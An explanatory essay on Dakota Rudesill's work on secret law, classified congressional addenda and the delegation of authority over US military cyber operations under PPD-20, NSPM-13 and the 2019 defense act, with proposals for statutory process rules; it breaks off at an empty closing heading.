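# Dakota Rudesill on secret law, military cyber operations and civilian control

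## The chapter and what Rudesill means by secret law

*Cyber Operations, Legal Secrecy, and Civil-Military Relations* is a 2020 book chapter by Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University. It examines who in the US government decides when the military may use cyber operations, which use computer code to spy on, disrupt or damage networks and anything that depends on them. According to the abstract, Congress and the president have grown comfortable with giving military commanders broad authority over cyber tools, some of it through classified documents that have the force of law. Rudesill argues that operations launched without careful planning among agencies and review by the president carry more operational risk and undermine the norms of civil-military relations, the dealings between the armed forces and the civilians they answer to. He argues that Congress should use its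 constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces to improve both how these decisions are made and the balance between secrecy and openness.

The chapter appeared in *Reconsidering American Civil-Military Relations*, which Lionel Beehner, Risa Brooks and Daniel Maurer edited for Oxford University Press. It is not in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2019), Herbert Lin and Amy Zegart's collection on offensive cyber operations. The Brookings contents list for that book has no chapter by Rudesill.

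Rudesill came to secret law through work on budgets and legislation. Rudesill's Ohio State CV lists two years (2001–3) as the Senate Budget Committee's senior analyst for defense, intelligence and international affairs, and a year (2009–10) as a special assistant at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies. Most of the scholarship since then concerns government secrecy, how Congress legislates, and nuclear weapons. Rudesill also consulted for a Senate committee in 2017 and 2020 on legislation to manage secret law. The cyber chapter applies an existing theory of secret law to a new kind of weapon, so this section explains the theory first.

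### Civilian control

Civilian control is the rule that elected and appointed civilians, not officers, decide when and how the country uses military force. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished two ways of securing it. Under subjective control, civilians keep the military obedient by maximizing their own power over it. Because civilians are never a single group, this usually means that a particular party, class or branch of government gains that power and ties officers to its own politics. Under objective control, civilians set the political ends and give officers professional autonomy over how to fight, and in return the officer corps stays out of politics. Huntington preferred objective control, and much of the later American debate has been about how far that autonomy extends.

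Cyber operations make that boundary harder to find. A single approval can settle both whether to break into another country's network in peacetime, which looks like a political choice, and how to do it, which looks like a technical one. Jensen and Work (2018), in *Cyber Civil-Military Relations*, describe the civilian task as creating the policy within which agencies write strategy and establishing how the country may legally act in the digital domain. That leaves open who approves a given operation, which is the decision Rudesill worries about. If the rule on who approves operations is classified, people outside a small circle cannot check whether anyone is following it or whether it was sensible in the first place.

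### Secret law and secret facts

In *Classified Legislation*, Rudesill (2016) defines secret law as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished." He says he does not mean the phrase as an accusation, though it is often used as one, and that he has high regard for the officials who write and carry out these documents.

The definition depends on separating law from fact. An agency's access to a certain foreign server is a secret fact, and so is the name of the person who supplied the password. An unpublished directive specifying which official may order the server disabled, and whom that official must consult first, is secret law. Almost everyone accepts that a government must keep some facts secret. In his 2015 *Harvard National Security Journal* article, "Coming to Terms with Secret Law," Rudesill contends that the constitutional norm against secret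 law is stronger than any norm against secret facts, because citizens who cannot read the law cannot change it. Law and fact are harder to separate in practice. A limit on the staff of a covert program, for example, is a binding rule that also reveals a fact about the program to anyone who reads it.

According to Rudesill, all three branches produce secret law. In the executive branch, it consists of classified presidential orders (such as PPD-20 and NSPM-13, the directives on cyber operations) and unpublished Justice Department opinions. In one such opinion, from 2010, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen then in Yemen. A drone strike killed him the next year, and the public first read the opinion, with redactions, in 2014.

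The judicial examples come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for surveillance in closed session. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the government to obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. From 2006, the court accepted an interpretation of "relevant" broad enough to cover Americans' telephone records in bulk. The statute was public, but hardly anyone could have guessed how the court interpreted it before newspapers published a leaked order in June 2013.

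Congress's contribution, the least known of these, consists of classified addenda, which are secret documents that accompany three annual statutes: the Intelligence Authorization Act, the National Defense Authorization Act and the Department of Defense Appropriations Act. Before the 1970s, Rudesill writes, Congress mostly governed secret programs through vaguely worded public statutes and confidential letters to the agencies. Then the Church and Pike committees investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, and many observers concluded that Congress had relied too much on trust. The addenda were part of the settlement that followed. They let Congress control secret programs in detail without disclosing them. Rudesill notes that the addenda do not leak, and he sees no obvious alternative to them.

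### How a public statute gives force to a secret document

An addendum is not law on its own. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a bill and present it to the president, who signs the bill but not the committee documents that accompany it. Congress gets around this by referring to the addendum in the bill's public text. The intelligence act does this roughly as follows.

1. The intelligence committees draw up a classified Schedule of Authorizations, with tables of money and personnel. They keep it in a secure room, where members of Congress may read it. Few do.
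2. The committees put a sentence in the public bill, usually in section 102, under which the authorized amounts and personnel levels "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations."
3. Both houses pass the bill and the president signs it. The sentence is now ordinary public law.
4. To learn what the sentence requires, an agency has to open the Schedule. Congress's explanatory reports often add that the Schedule "has the legal status of public law."

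Legislators use the same device for material that is not secret. For example, a statute may adopt a published engineering code instead of reprinting it, though in that case builders can obtain the code.

These references vary widely in reach. From 1991 to 2002 the defense authorization acts incorporated their entire classified addenda, as did the defense appropriations acts from 1991 to 1995. More recent acts tend to give force only to the budget tables. Other provisions cover a single subject. The appropriations act for 2004 shut down Total Information Awareness, a controversial program for mining domestic data, and provided for a replacement described only in the classified annex. *Tracking Congress's Library of Secret Law* (Rudesill 2017) points out that the appropriations act for 2016 required the Pentagon to notify Congress in the manner set out in an addendum before spending money on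 certain foreign or irregular forces. That provision bears directly on civilian control, and it runs counter to the cyber chapter's complaint because Congress used a secret rule to restrain the military.

### The count

For the 2015 article, Rudesill reviewed the public record of the three annual acts, both statutes and committee reports, for the Congresses that sat between 1977 and 2015. Rudesill counted a provision if one could reasonably read it as giving an addendum legal force. Over 36 years of such references, Rudesill found 124 provisions in 68 public laws, about half of them incorporating an addendum in whole or in part. Congress also produced at least 271 reports with classified addenda. The practice has been bipartisan, with six presidents and 37 congressional majorities taking part.

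Rudesill scored conservatively. The defense authorization act for 2014 mentioned that the classified annex "addressed" military support for intelligence operations, but he left this mention out of the tally because "addressed" does not clearly require compliance.

According to Rudesill, Congress wrote more of these provisions in 2011–15 than in all of 1977–92. The size of the increase is unclear. The 2017 update gives 19 provisions for the two Congresses of 2011–15 "taken together," and four to seven for a typical Congress up to the mid-2000s. But even at four per Congress, the eight Congresses of 1977–92 would have written 32, more than the 19 given for 2011–15. Either the early Congresses fell well below the typical range, or 19 is the figure for a single Congress. Both articles agree that the numbers rose late in the period.

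Rudesill offers two possible explanations for the rising count. Distrust between the branches may have led Congress to control the executive more tightly, or Congress may simply have been drafting more narrowly and so needed more provisions to do the same work. If the second explanation is right, the amount of secret text with legal force could have stayed level, or even shrunk, while the count rose, since one clause of the 1991 kind gave legal force to an entire addendum. Nobody outside government can settle this, because Congress has never released an addendum, even in redacted form, and the public does not know how long any of them is. Typically, less than two percent of the laws enacted in a session create secret law.

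The trend is established only to about 2017. The Congress of 2015–17 enacted ten such provisions, and Rudesill attributes the drop to two annual acts, containing four more, that were not enacted until the following Congress. Including those four brings the total to 14, twice the top of the old range. In March 2025, a CV at Ohio State's Mershon Center (2025) listed a study of the 115th to 118th Congresses (2017 to early 2025) as work in progress. A later CV from Rudesill omits that study, and the only published update it lists is the 2017 article.

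A more basic limit of the count, for the cyber argument, is that it covers only Congress. The addenda do cover some cyber matters. The House Intelligence Committee listed initiatives to prevent cyberattacks among the things its 2016 bill funded, and added that most of its recommendations were in the classified annexes. But the best-known authorities for military cyber operations are presidential directives, and no comparable count of those exists. Rudesill has since emphasized executive-branch secret law too. A January 2025 article, as summarized on Just Security's *Secret Law* page, calls sunlight on it "uniquely important" because it can give legal cover to overbroad and unaccountable action.

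### Is it secret, and is it law?

Some lawyers who have worked with these documents reject the name "secret law", including Robert Litt, general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from 2009 to 2017, and Christopher Donesa, a former chief counsel of the House Intelligence Committee. The title of Donesa (2014), *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*, questions both words, but the paper is mainly about section 215 and what Congress knew and intended when it legislated, and it discusses the addenda only briefly.

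Applied to the addenda, the objection would be that they are not really secret, because public statutes and committee reports refer to them and every member of Congress may read them. They would also not be a separate body of law, because any legal force they have comes from a statute that Congress passed openly. Litt's version of the objection has to be narrow, because Rudesill reports that the Intelligence Community's top lawyer, the post Litt then held, agrees that the Schedule has the legal status of public law. Someone who accepts that can still object to the term "secret law" but cannot deny that the Schedule is binding.

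Rudesill answers largely by pointing to the definition. It is enough that an agency must comply with the Schedule and the public cannot read it. To the common remark that the addenda are only budget numbers, Rudesill replies that the public reports repeatedly refer to detailed congressional direction inside them.

A fair amount of this dispute is about words. Both sides can agree that the reference to the addenda is public and their contents are not. Rudesill's terms allow for this distinction, since he reserves "deeply secret law" for law whose existence is itself unknown, which does not describe the addenda. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has published a long report on secret law, likewise treats what counts as "law" and when law is "secret" as separate questions.

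Whether agencies must obey directions that no statute incorporates is a separate question, and the answer affects how they spend money. In its explanatory statement for the 2016 appropriations act, Congress told agencies that they were "expected to fully comply" with the classified annex. The Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that such expectations in committee reports do not legally bind an agency spending a lump sum. An agency may still comply out of prudence, since the same committees write next year's budget. By Rudesill's own definition, unincorporated text would seem to fall outside secret law, however faithfully agencies follow it.

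The best defense of the addenda is much weaker when applied to presidential directives. Congress gives an addendum legal force through a public statute, and its members can read the addendum itself. But a president can sign a classified order on cyber operations that no public statute mentions and that Congress has never voted on.

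## How authority over cyber operations reached commanders, and why that strains civilian control

Suppose Russian hackers are attacking American hospitals from a server rented in a friendly country, without its government's knowledge. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, wants to break into the server and shut it down. The operation is small, but someone has to decide whether to warn the host country and whether to give up the access an intelligence agency is already using to read the hackers' traffic, and to judge whether Russia might retaliate. Between 2012 and 2018, the number of officials with a say in such decisions fell sharply.

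### Under PPD-20

*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) describes PPD-20, President Obama's 2012 directive, as the first known White House policy on offensive cyber operations. The directive required "specific presidential approval" for operations with significant consequences, as quoted in the opening chapter of *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*. Shutting down one rented server might not have met that threshold, but Cyber Command would still have had to submit its proposal to a review that required consensus among several departments, including Defense and State.

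Jensen and Work describe several participants who had reasons to object. Diplomats spoke up for third countries and often steered the government toward law enforcement or administrative remedies, while intelligence officers did not want to lose a source. Nobody at the working level settled disputes, so a disagreement about the server could have dragged on. Jensen and Work add that major participants often pursued their missions through other processes, under separate authorities. When agencies can go around a strict review, it gives civilians less control than its text suggests.

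The public could not read any of these rules until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the directive. The text is still technically classified, although anyone can find it online. PPD-20 was therefore also secret law, but it was stricter than the order that replaced it. Rudesill objects to both secrecy and permissive authority, but one can exist without the other.

### Under NSPM-13

Nakashima (2018) reported in *Trump Gives the Military More Latitude to Use Offensive Cyber Tools* that President Trump had signed an order on August 15, 2018, loosening the Obama rules. The order delegated authority to the defense secretary to disrupt or degrade an adversary's network, or to stop an attack already under way. The text of the order, NSPM-13, is not public, so outsiders know it mainly from officials' descriptions. According to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, Paul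 Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that the order allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" for "time-sensitive military operations". Lin cites a member of the Joint Staff who explained that whoever receives the authority can also make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise belong to the National Security Council.

So the defense secretary could approve the attack on the server and also decide how much to consult anyone else. The State Department could still object, but the Pentagon could override it without explaining why and without the White House knowing, according to a 2022 Washington Post report that Lin quotes. CyberScoop likewise reports that the Pentagon had become used to giving other agencies only a pro forma briefing at the start of an operation.

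Some former officials say that critics exaggerate the order's reach. Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy at Trump's National Security Council, told CyberScoop that it contains checks and balances and does not let the Pentagon act unilaterally. The Joint Staff member said that some decisions would always stay with the president. Lin accepts this but is not much reassured, because the public does not know which decisions those are. Lin wants the policy to give examples, such as requiring the president's approval for an operation that could affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, but usually not for one against space systems.

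Officials say the order moved decisions from the president and a group of agencies to the defense secretary, who is also a civilian. It is less clear how much authority secretaries have since passed down to officers. Nakashima presented the order as part of an effort to give commanders more leeway, and Jensen and Work thought that in theory it let Cyber Command attack at short notice without White House approval. Some officers would like to go further. In January 2026, Rudd, who now heads Cyber Command, wrote in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA* that commanders in the field should be able to use cyber tools "at the lowest possible level", balanced with strategic oversight. There is good public evidence that other civilians lost influence, but weaker evidence that officers gained the final say.

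### What Congress changed

In 2018 Congress removed another obstacle, which came from the law on covert action. That law requires a written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees for activities meant to influence events abroad without the US role being acknowledged. Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that a finding prevents the president from later denying knowledge of the program, which gives the White House a reason to screen out bad ideas.

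The server operation could easily look like covert action, since Cyber Command might not want anyone to know who had broken in. The statute exempts traditional military activities, but lawyers disagreed about what "traditional" meant. Some asked whether cyber operations resembled older military operations closely enough. Others relied on a compromise between Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration. Under that compromise, the exemption covered operations that service members both commanded and carried out, if hostilities were under way or the president or defense secretary had approved operational planning for them. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether one server in a friendly country was connected closely enough to any approved plan.

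Congress tried to settle the question in 2011, but the language it enacted was too vague. Section 1632 of the defense authorization act for 2019 was much clearer. It makes any "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" a traditional military activity. "Clandestine" normally means only that the target should not notice the operation. The act's broader definition also covers operations in which the US role will not be apparent or acknowledged, which were the ones that had caused the dispute. In the report accompanying the act, legislators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on interagency deliberations about the question.

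The server operation now needs no finding, but the president or the defense secretary must authorize it. Chesney considers this a weaker check because the authorization need not be in writing or involve the White House. The act also lists the circumstances in which such an operation qualifies, but one of them is that the president or the secretary has directed it, so the list may add nothing.

Section 1642 of the same act authorizes Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action" in foreign cyberspace against an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and the defense secretary, or their deputies, determine whether such a campaign exists. Whether the section applied to the hospital attacks would depend largely on whether these officials held the Russian government responsible for the hackers.

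Along with this freedom, Congress imposed duties to inform the Senate and House Armed Services Committees. Chesney describes the main duties as they stood in 2020.

| Occasion | What the defense secretary must provide | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | A briefing on all offensive and significant cyber operations, including the legal authority for them | 2013 |
| An operation meant to have effects abroad, outside places where US forces are involved in hostilities | Written notice within 48 hours | 2017 |
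| Legal review of a cyber weapon | A quarterly notice about such reviews, and notice within 48 hours when the military uses a reviewed weapon | 2017 |
| The president delegates cyber authority to the secretary | A description of that authority within 15 days, and notice within 15 days of any concept of operations the secretary approves under it | 2019 |

Under these rules, the committees should get written notice of the server operation within two days, but the public need not learn of it.

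Chesney's view that the whole framework is "surprisingly robust" is the most direct challenge to Rudesill's account. Rudesill sees Congress growing comfortable with permissive grants of authority, but Chesney sees it legislating in public and matching each new freedom with new oversight. Chesney also says that finding out how well the notification duties work would take further research, including extensive interviews.

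The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, put to the Pentagon's nominee for cyber policy in 2025, describe the notices of sensitive operations as vague and lacking the information needed for adequate oversight. The committee also complained that some required cyber reports were several years late. Sutton replied that the department expected to finish most or all of the highest-priority reports by early summer. This is the clearest harm on the public record, and the complaint comes from a committee that receives the notices. The duties exist, as Chesney says, but the Pentagon has not met them well enough for that committee to do its job.

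### What became of NSPM-13

The Biden administration set out to narrow the order in 2022. The State and Defense departments agreed that State should have more say over third-party notifications, which concern whether and how the United States tells a country that it plans to enter that country's networks to stop an adversary. The server raises this same problem. According to the Post report, the Pentagon would also have to keep the White House and the State Department informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. The change as reported would not have given State a veto, but the president's staff would at least have known about the dispute.

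It is unclear when, or in what form, the change took effect. Biden had not signed the agreement when CyberScoop described it, and that July Defense One's *The Biden Administration Wants To Standardize How the U.S. Conducts Cyber Operations* (2022) still reported a review in progress. But The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware* treats the change as complete, citing the Post.

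NSPM-13 outlasted Biden's presidency. In 2025 Sutton promised senators that she would reassess both the order and the law on traditional military activity, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that NSPM-13 still governed which agencies could launch cyber operations and how they got authorization. The White House planned to re-examine the order as part of a new cyber strategy, which it released in March 2026. Because the order is classified, a president could revise or replace it without the public finding out.

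As of 2026, the statute is the most reliable guide that people outside government have to who approves operations. It requires the president or the defense secretary to authorize clandestine military cyber operations. The government keeps secret which of these operations the secretary may approve and which only the president may approve.

The statutory chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary to the commander, so civilian control within the Pentagon depends heavily on the secretary. Congress created the post of assistant secretary for cyber policy partly to strengthen civilian control. But Sutton (2026) told the House in *CYBERCOM Posture* that the assistant secretary's direct authority over Cyber Command covers matters such as readiness, equipment and civilian staff, and excludes operational decisions. The assistant secretary therefore cannot approve or stop the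 attack on the server.

A newer presidential memorandum restores wide consultation for one kind of operation. In August 2026 Trump authorized vetted private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal organizations under the government's "direction, control, and authority" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the State, Treasury, War and Justice departments and the intelligence community among those that must coordinate on operations. The workflow they must follow is in a classified annex, so the rules combine broad consultation with secrecy, as PPD-20 did.

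### From delegation to risk

The abstract of *Cyber Operations, Legal Secrecy, and Civil-Military Relations* describes how these grants of authority lead to the risks and weakened norms Rudesill warns of. Commanders can use cyber tools more easily and more often. Civilian officials understand the tools poorly, and the tools are cheap and fast enough to encourage their use short of war.

There is good evidence that the military's cyber tools became easier to use. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former general counsel, told CyberScoop that NSPM-13 was key to the command's success because the command no longer had to return to the White House for each operation. There is less evidence that the military used the tools more often. Chesney mentions an operation that disrupted a Russian troll farm's networks during the 2018 midterm elections and another against Iranian assets in 2019, but the disclosed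 cases are too few to show how often such operations took place.

Rudesill argues that cyber tools are hard to monitor because they vary so much in design and use, and that the civilians who decide on their use are often the people least familiar with them. Some civilians do have technical expertise, such as Sutton, an electrical engineer who spent 15 years at Sandia National Laboratories and promised to recruit more civilian cyber experts. Such hiring would do much to fix a lack of knowledge, but the civil-military scholars Alice Friend and Sharon Weiner find that civilian deference to the military is not only a matter of who holds the information. If they are right, even well-informed officials may defer, which would make the problem harder to fix but also less specific to cyber operations.

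The low cost and quick effect of cyber operations also weaken some legal checks. The executive branch judges whether a military action counts as "war" or "hostilities" largely by the danger to American service members. Chesney concludes that, under this test, a cyber operation on its own would hardly ever need authorization from Congress or start the 60-day clock of the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities that Congress has not approved. He warns that the test is increasingly dated because technology now lets the United States coerce other countries without putting troops at risk.

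Using force short of war can sometimes be the less dangerous choice, though. The US carried out its 2019 cyber operation against Iran after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. The White House was reportedly considering missile strikes at the time, and Chesney describes the operation's effect as de-escalatory. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who study cyber conflict, think fears of escalation may be overblown. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution argues that norms against escalation are beginning to take hold. Lin disagrees with much of Schneider's argument, but both want the policy to state clearly what the Pentagon may do on its own authority. A reader can therefore share Rudesill's objection to unclear delegation without expecting cyber operations to start a war.

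The dispute over review is partly about speed. Corn argues that delegation loses its purpose if the National Security Council has to decide each case. In the server example, the hackers might have moved to another machine before the council met. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, replies that speed is only one consideration. He would make the review broader and more senior as the diplomatic risk, the destructive effect or the chance of setting a precedent rises. The server operation would cause little destruction but may carry a high diplomatic risk.

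There is some evidence that American cyber operations strain relations with allies. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told CyberScoop that many allies had long bristled at these operations, and that many also feared being drawn into a confrontation because of something Cyber Command did in their networks. Since the resentment was longstanding, NSPM-13 probably did not cause all of the strain. Neither Daniel nor Herr pointed to a particular operation that went wrong for lack of review.

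The worst outcomes remain hypothetical. Jensen and Work imagine Cyber Command discovering an intrusion into American infrastructure during a large Russian military exercise, assuming the worst, and attacking Russian command facilities. They support the scenario with historical research, including Jack Snyder's finding that insular military organizations before the First World War exaggerated what they could gain by attacking. This history makes the risk plausible but does not show how large it is in a modern cyber command.

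Officials and legislators agree that PPD-20's review process was slow, but they have not publicly identified an operation that failed because of the delay. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staff member who helped draft the 2018 legislation, conceded that nobody would know whether Biden's changes were an overcorrection until an operation failed.

Jensen and Work propose a compromise that meets much of Corn's objection. Agencies would argue about likely situations in advance and agree on a set of responses. Civilian officials would approve these responses and revisit them periodically, and Cyber Command could then act quickly within them. For instance, the State Department might agree beforehand which host countries to warn before an attack on a server in their territory. The compromise would work less well for situations nobody had foreseen.

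The claim that delegation weakens civil-military norms is the hardest to test. TurnTo23's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia in early 2025, although Axios' *Editing Russia out of the U.S. cyber playbook* (2025) reports that a senior Pentagon official declined to confirm the order. If the reports of a pause are right, a civilian could still halt a whole category of operations, which is some evidence against the claim that commanders are no longer under civilian control. The pause doesn't show much about whether other agencies had a chance to weigh the decision.

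Jason Healey and Paul Rosenzweig argue in *Coming Soon?* (2025) that a president would face few legal or procedural obstacles if he ordered the military to conduct offensive cyber operations on American networks against people he had declared enemies. By November, in *Cyber Operations on Domestic Networks Redux*, they thought such operations against Antifa might already be on the way. Their forecast reverses the usual worry about commanders acting on their own, since the military would be obeying an elected civilian. The additional presidential review that Rudesill wants would not help if the president gave the order.

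## What Congress could do about it

PPD-20 restrained cyber operations only until another president replaced it. A statute would be harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal one by signing a classified order. This is one reason Rudesill's chapter turns to Congress, and to Article I, Section 8, Clause 14 of the Constitution, which lets Congress "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces." Two years earlier, *The Land and Naval Forces Clause* (Rudesill, 2018) had argued that the clause gives Congress more power than lawyers usually assume.

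### One clause, two powers

Lawyers agree that the clause lets Congress write the military's criminal code and regulate its internal affairs, such as training, organization and personnel. Rudesill calls this the Internal Regulation power. He argues that the clause also contains an External Government power over operations that affect people outside the forces, at home or abroad. Congress could use the first power to make rules for punishing a Cyber Command officer who leaks a password, but it would need the second, or another constitutional power, to make a rule on who must approve that officer's attack on a foreign server.

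The textual argument presumes that each word in the Constitution adds meaning, so "Government" and "Regulation" should mean different things. Neighboring clauses also pair words with different meanings, as when they let Congress "raise and support" armies and "provide and maintain" a navy. The closest parallel is Clause 16, which separates "organizing, arming, and disciplining" the militia from "governing" the part of it in federal service. There, governing seems to mean controlling forces while the country is using them. But Rudesill concedes that dictionaries of the period defined "govern" partly as "regulate" and "regulate" partly as "govern", so the drafters may have used two words for one idea.

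He also cites a 2013 case, *United States v. Kebodeaux*, in which the Supreme Court quoted the clause but left out "Government" without explanation. Rudesill treats the omission as an invitation to work out what the word means. That reads a lot into an ellipsis, since the case was about whether a former serviceman had to register as a sex offender.

The founding history is mixed on whether Congress can direct military operations. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, let Congress make rules for the forces "and directing their operations." The convention of 1787 kept the power to make rules but dropped the words about directing operations. Justice Department lawyers in the Reagan years took this to mean that Congress had lost control over operations. Rudesill, following the legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman, replies that the deletion proves little because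 the convention also rejected two plans to give direction of the military to the executive. James Madison's notes from the convention describe direction as an "executive function," but he later told the delegates in Virginia that the "direction and regulation" of the forces belonged to Congress.

Later practice gives the second power less support than the text does. Rudesill counted 235 House bills and joint resolutions from 2011 to 2016 whose sponsors cited the clause as authority. 127 concerned internal regulation and only 12 concerned operations, including one to set conditions on killing US citizens. In another 90, sponsors misread the clause as a power to make rules for the whole government. The Supreme Court has also mostly applied the clause to internal matters. The main judicial support for Rudesill is Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), the case that ended President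 Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson wrote that the clause may let Congress "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions." Rudesill concludes that the evidence makes a two-power reading reasonable but does not require it.

Rudesill applies the clause to what he calls "cyberization," the growing dependence of security, society and the economy on computers. He argues that standing rules matter more now that Congress authorizes wars only after a catastrophe and passes its funding bills late. He describes the cyber provisions of the annual defense acts as an emerging framework that resembles the covert action statute in some ways. The act for 2012, for example, affirmed that the president could order offensive cyber operations but subjected them to the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution. None of these provisions cites a constitutional basis, and Rudesill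 thinks the clause is the best one available.

This account is more favorable to Congress than the abstract of the 2020 chapter, which describes legislators as comfortable with broad grants of authority. The two judgments are compatible, because the cyber provisions give permission and require reports but contain little about how officials should reach a decision. A new statute would add rules for that process.

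### Would a statute bind the president?

John Yoo, who wrote several of the Justice Department's broadest opinions on presidential power after the September 11 attacks, argues that Congress cannot use an ordinary statute to set rules for how a president uses the armed forces. In his view, Congress can refuse money or impeach the president, and voters can elect someone else. The Bush administration's practical argument was that a hidden enemy who ignores the rules of war calls for a commander in chief who is free to act fast, and one could easily make the same argument about hackers.

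Rudesill argues mainly from history that Congress can limit military operations by statute. Before 1787 a "commander in chief" was an officer under legislative control, and George Washington followed Congress's instructions throughout the War of Independence. If the framers had meant to free the president from statutes on military operations, they would surely have argued about it, and the convention's records contain no such argument. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held that President Adams had exceeded his authority by ordering the Navy to seize American ships coming from France, because Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships going there. The Court did not cite the Commander in Chief Clause, so the case supports a power to limit operations but does not show where that power comes from.

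In January 2009, in the last week of the Bush administration, the Justice Department withdrew or qualified several of its post-2001 opinions and accepted that the clause lets Congress set standards for detaining, interrogating and transferring captives. It left open whether Congress could regulate other operations.

Saikrishna Prakash, another constitutional scholar, gives Congress more power than Rudesill does. He argues that the president and Congress share authority over operations, that Congress wins when they disagree, and that it can order military action as well as forbid it. Rudesill points out that some of the statutes Prakash relies on only gave permission. One, from 1811, "authorized" the president to occupy West Florida. (It was also an early secret law, since Congress at first kept it unpublished.) The Supreme Court also repeated in 2006 that "Congress cannot direct the conduct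 of campaigns." A cyber statute of the kind discussed here would not need the wider power Prakash describes, because it would set conditions for an attack rather than order one.

Recent work on rules of engagement, the instructions on when and how troops may use force, is closely related to the cyber question. Mansour's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations* (2026) argues from the Constitution's original meaning that Congress may enact such rules for campaigns abroad. Daniel Maurer, who co-edited the book containing Rudesill's chapter, reaches a similar conclusion from civil-military theory. Under Maurer's test, as Mansour describes it, discretionary operational decisions presumptively belong to the president, while Congress may legislate on decisions that carry out legal obligations. The choice of which server to attack seems to fall within the president's discretion.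 An approval procedure is harder to classify because it serves civilian control but also limits how quickly a commander can use that discretion.

Mansour also thinks that even a valid statute could fail in practice to stop a determined president. Presidents claim an independent duty to interpret the Constitution, a doctrine called presidential departmentalism, and judges are reluctant to intervene in national security. In past disputes over military operations, presidents' broad interpretations have generally prevailed.

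Barron and Lederman find firm historical support for only one military power that Congress cannot limit, the president's position at the top of the chain of command. A statute that sends more decisions up to the president would preserve that position, while one that let the secretary of state veto the president's decision would be much easier to challenge as unconstitutional.

### What a decision statute might contain

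Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, proposes a draft statute of this general kind for nuclear weapons. His Nuclear Forces Control Act borrows from the covert action statute and other national security laws. He calls the covert action statute and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "process statutes." They regulate how officials decide to use whatever legal authority the government already has.

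The proposal aims to confine nuclear use to two situations, and in both the president would need separate legal authority to use force:

- An adversary has launched a nuclear attack or is about to.
- No nuclear attack is imminent, officials have used the available time to compare nuclear and non-nuclear options, preferably through the National Security Council, and non-nuclear weapons would not be enough.

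The draft also includes funding restrictions and reporting requirements. Rudesill cites the planning of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as an example of a good process, which shows that agencies can deliberate together without revealing an operation. He wants the process in a statute because presidents can waive rules they have made for themselves. He admits the law might not stop a president determined to launch, but thinks it would give the people handling the weapons new grounds to resist an impulsive or illegal order.

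Other proposals would restrict the president more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* explains that one bill appears to forbid first use of nuclear weapons in any conflict without a declaration of war, which Congress has not issued since the Second World War. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the defense secretary and the attorney general to confirm a launch order and its legality. Rudesill cites their proposal but puts more weight on deliberation.

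Applying Rudesill's nuclear model to cyber operations is an inference. The president can decide alone to use nuclear weapons but may take no part in delegated cyber operations, so a cyber statute would have to move some decisions up to the president and involve more agencies in others. The nuclear model's exception for an attack in progress would also work poorly for cyber operations. Rudesill writes of a "daily deluge of cyber attacks", so the exception could cover much of what Cyber Command does.

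A cyber version might instead sort operations by their likely consequences. It could require the president's written approval for operations likely to cause serious damage, and consultation with the State Department before the military enters a friendly country's networks. The defense secretary could approve the rest within limits the agencies agreed on beforehand, which would partly answer Corn's objection about speed.

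For emergencies, Congress could borrow from the covert action statute, which lets a president who has no time to write a finding decide first but requires the decision in writing within 48 hours. Under a similar rule, Cyber Command could shut down the server behind the hospital attacks that night. Within two days, whoever approved the operation would have to record which agencies had a say, whether anyone had warned the host country, and what intelligence the government had given up. The committees, which already receive notice that an operation took place, could then see how officials had decided on it.

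Passing such a law would be difficult. Rudesill writes that Congress legislates less than it used to, and that it took two years to update the surveillance act after each of the major scandals of 2005 and 2013. The most likely place for the law is the annual defense act, which Congress has used for most of its cyber rules so far. Congress could put the procedure in that act's classified addendum. According to press reports Rudesill cites, Congress has used classified provisions to govern lethal drone operations. Using the addendum might strengthen civilian control, but the public would still be unable to read the rules, and Rudesill also calls for more openness.

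### Rules for secret law

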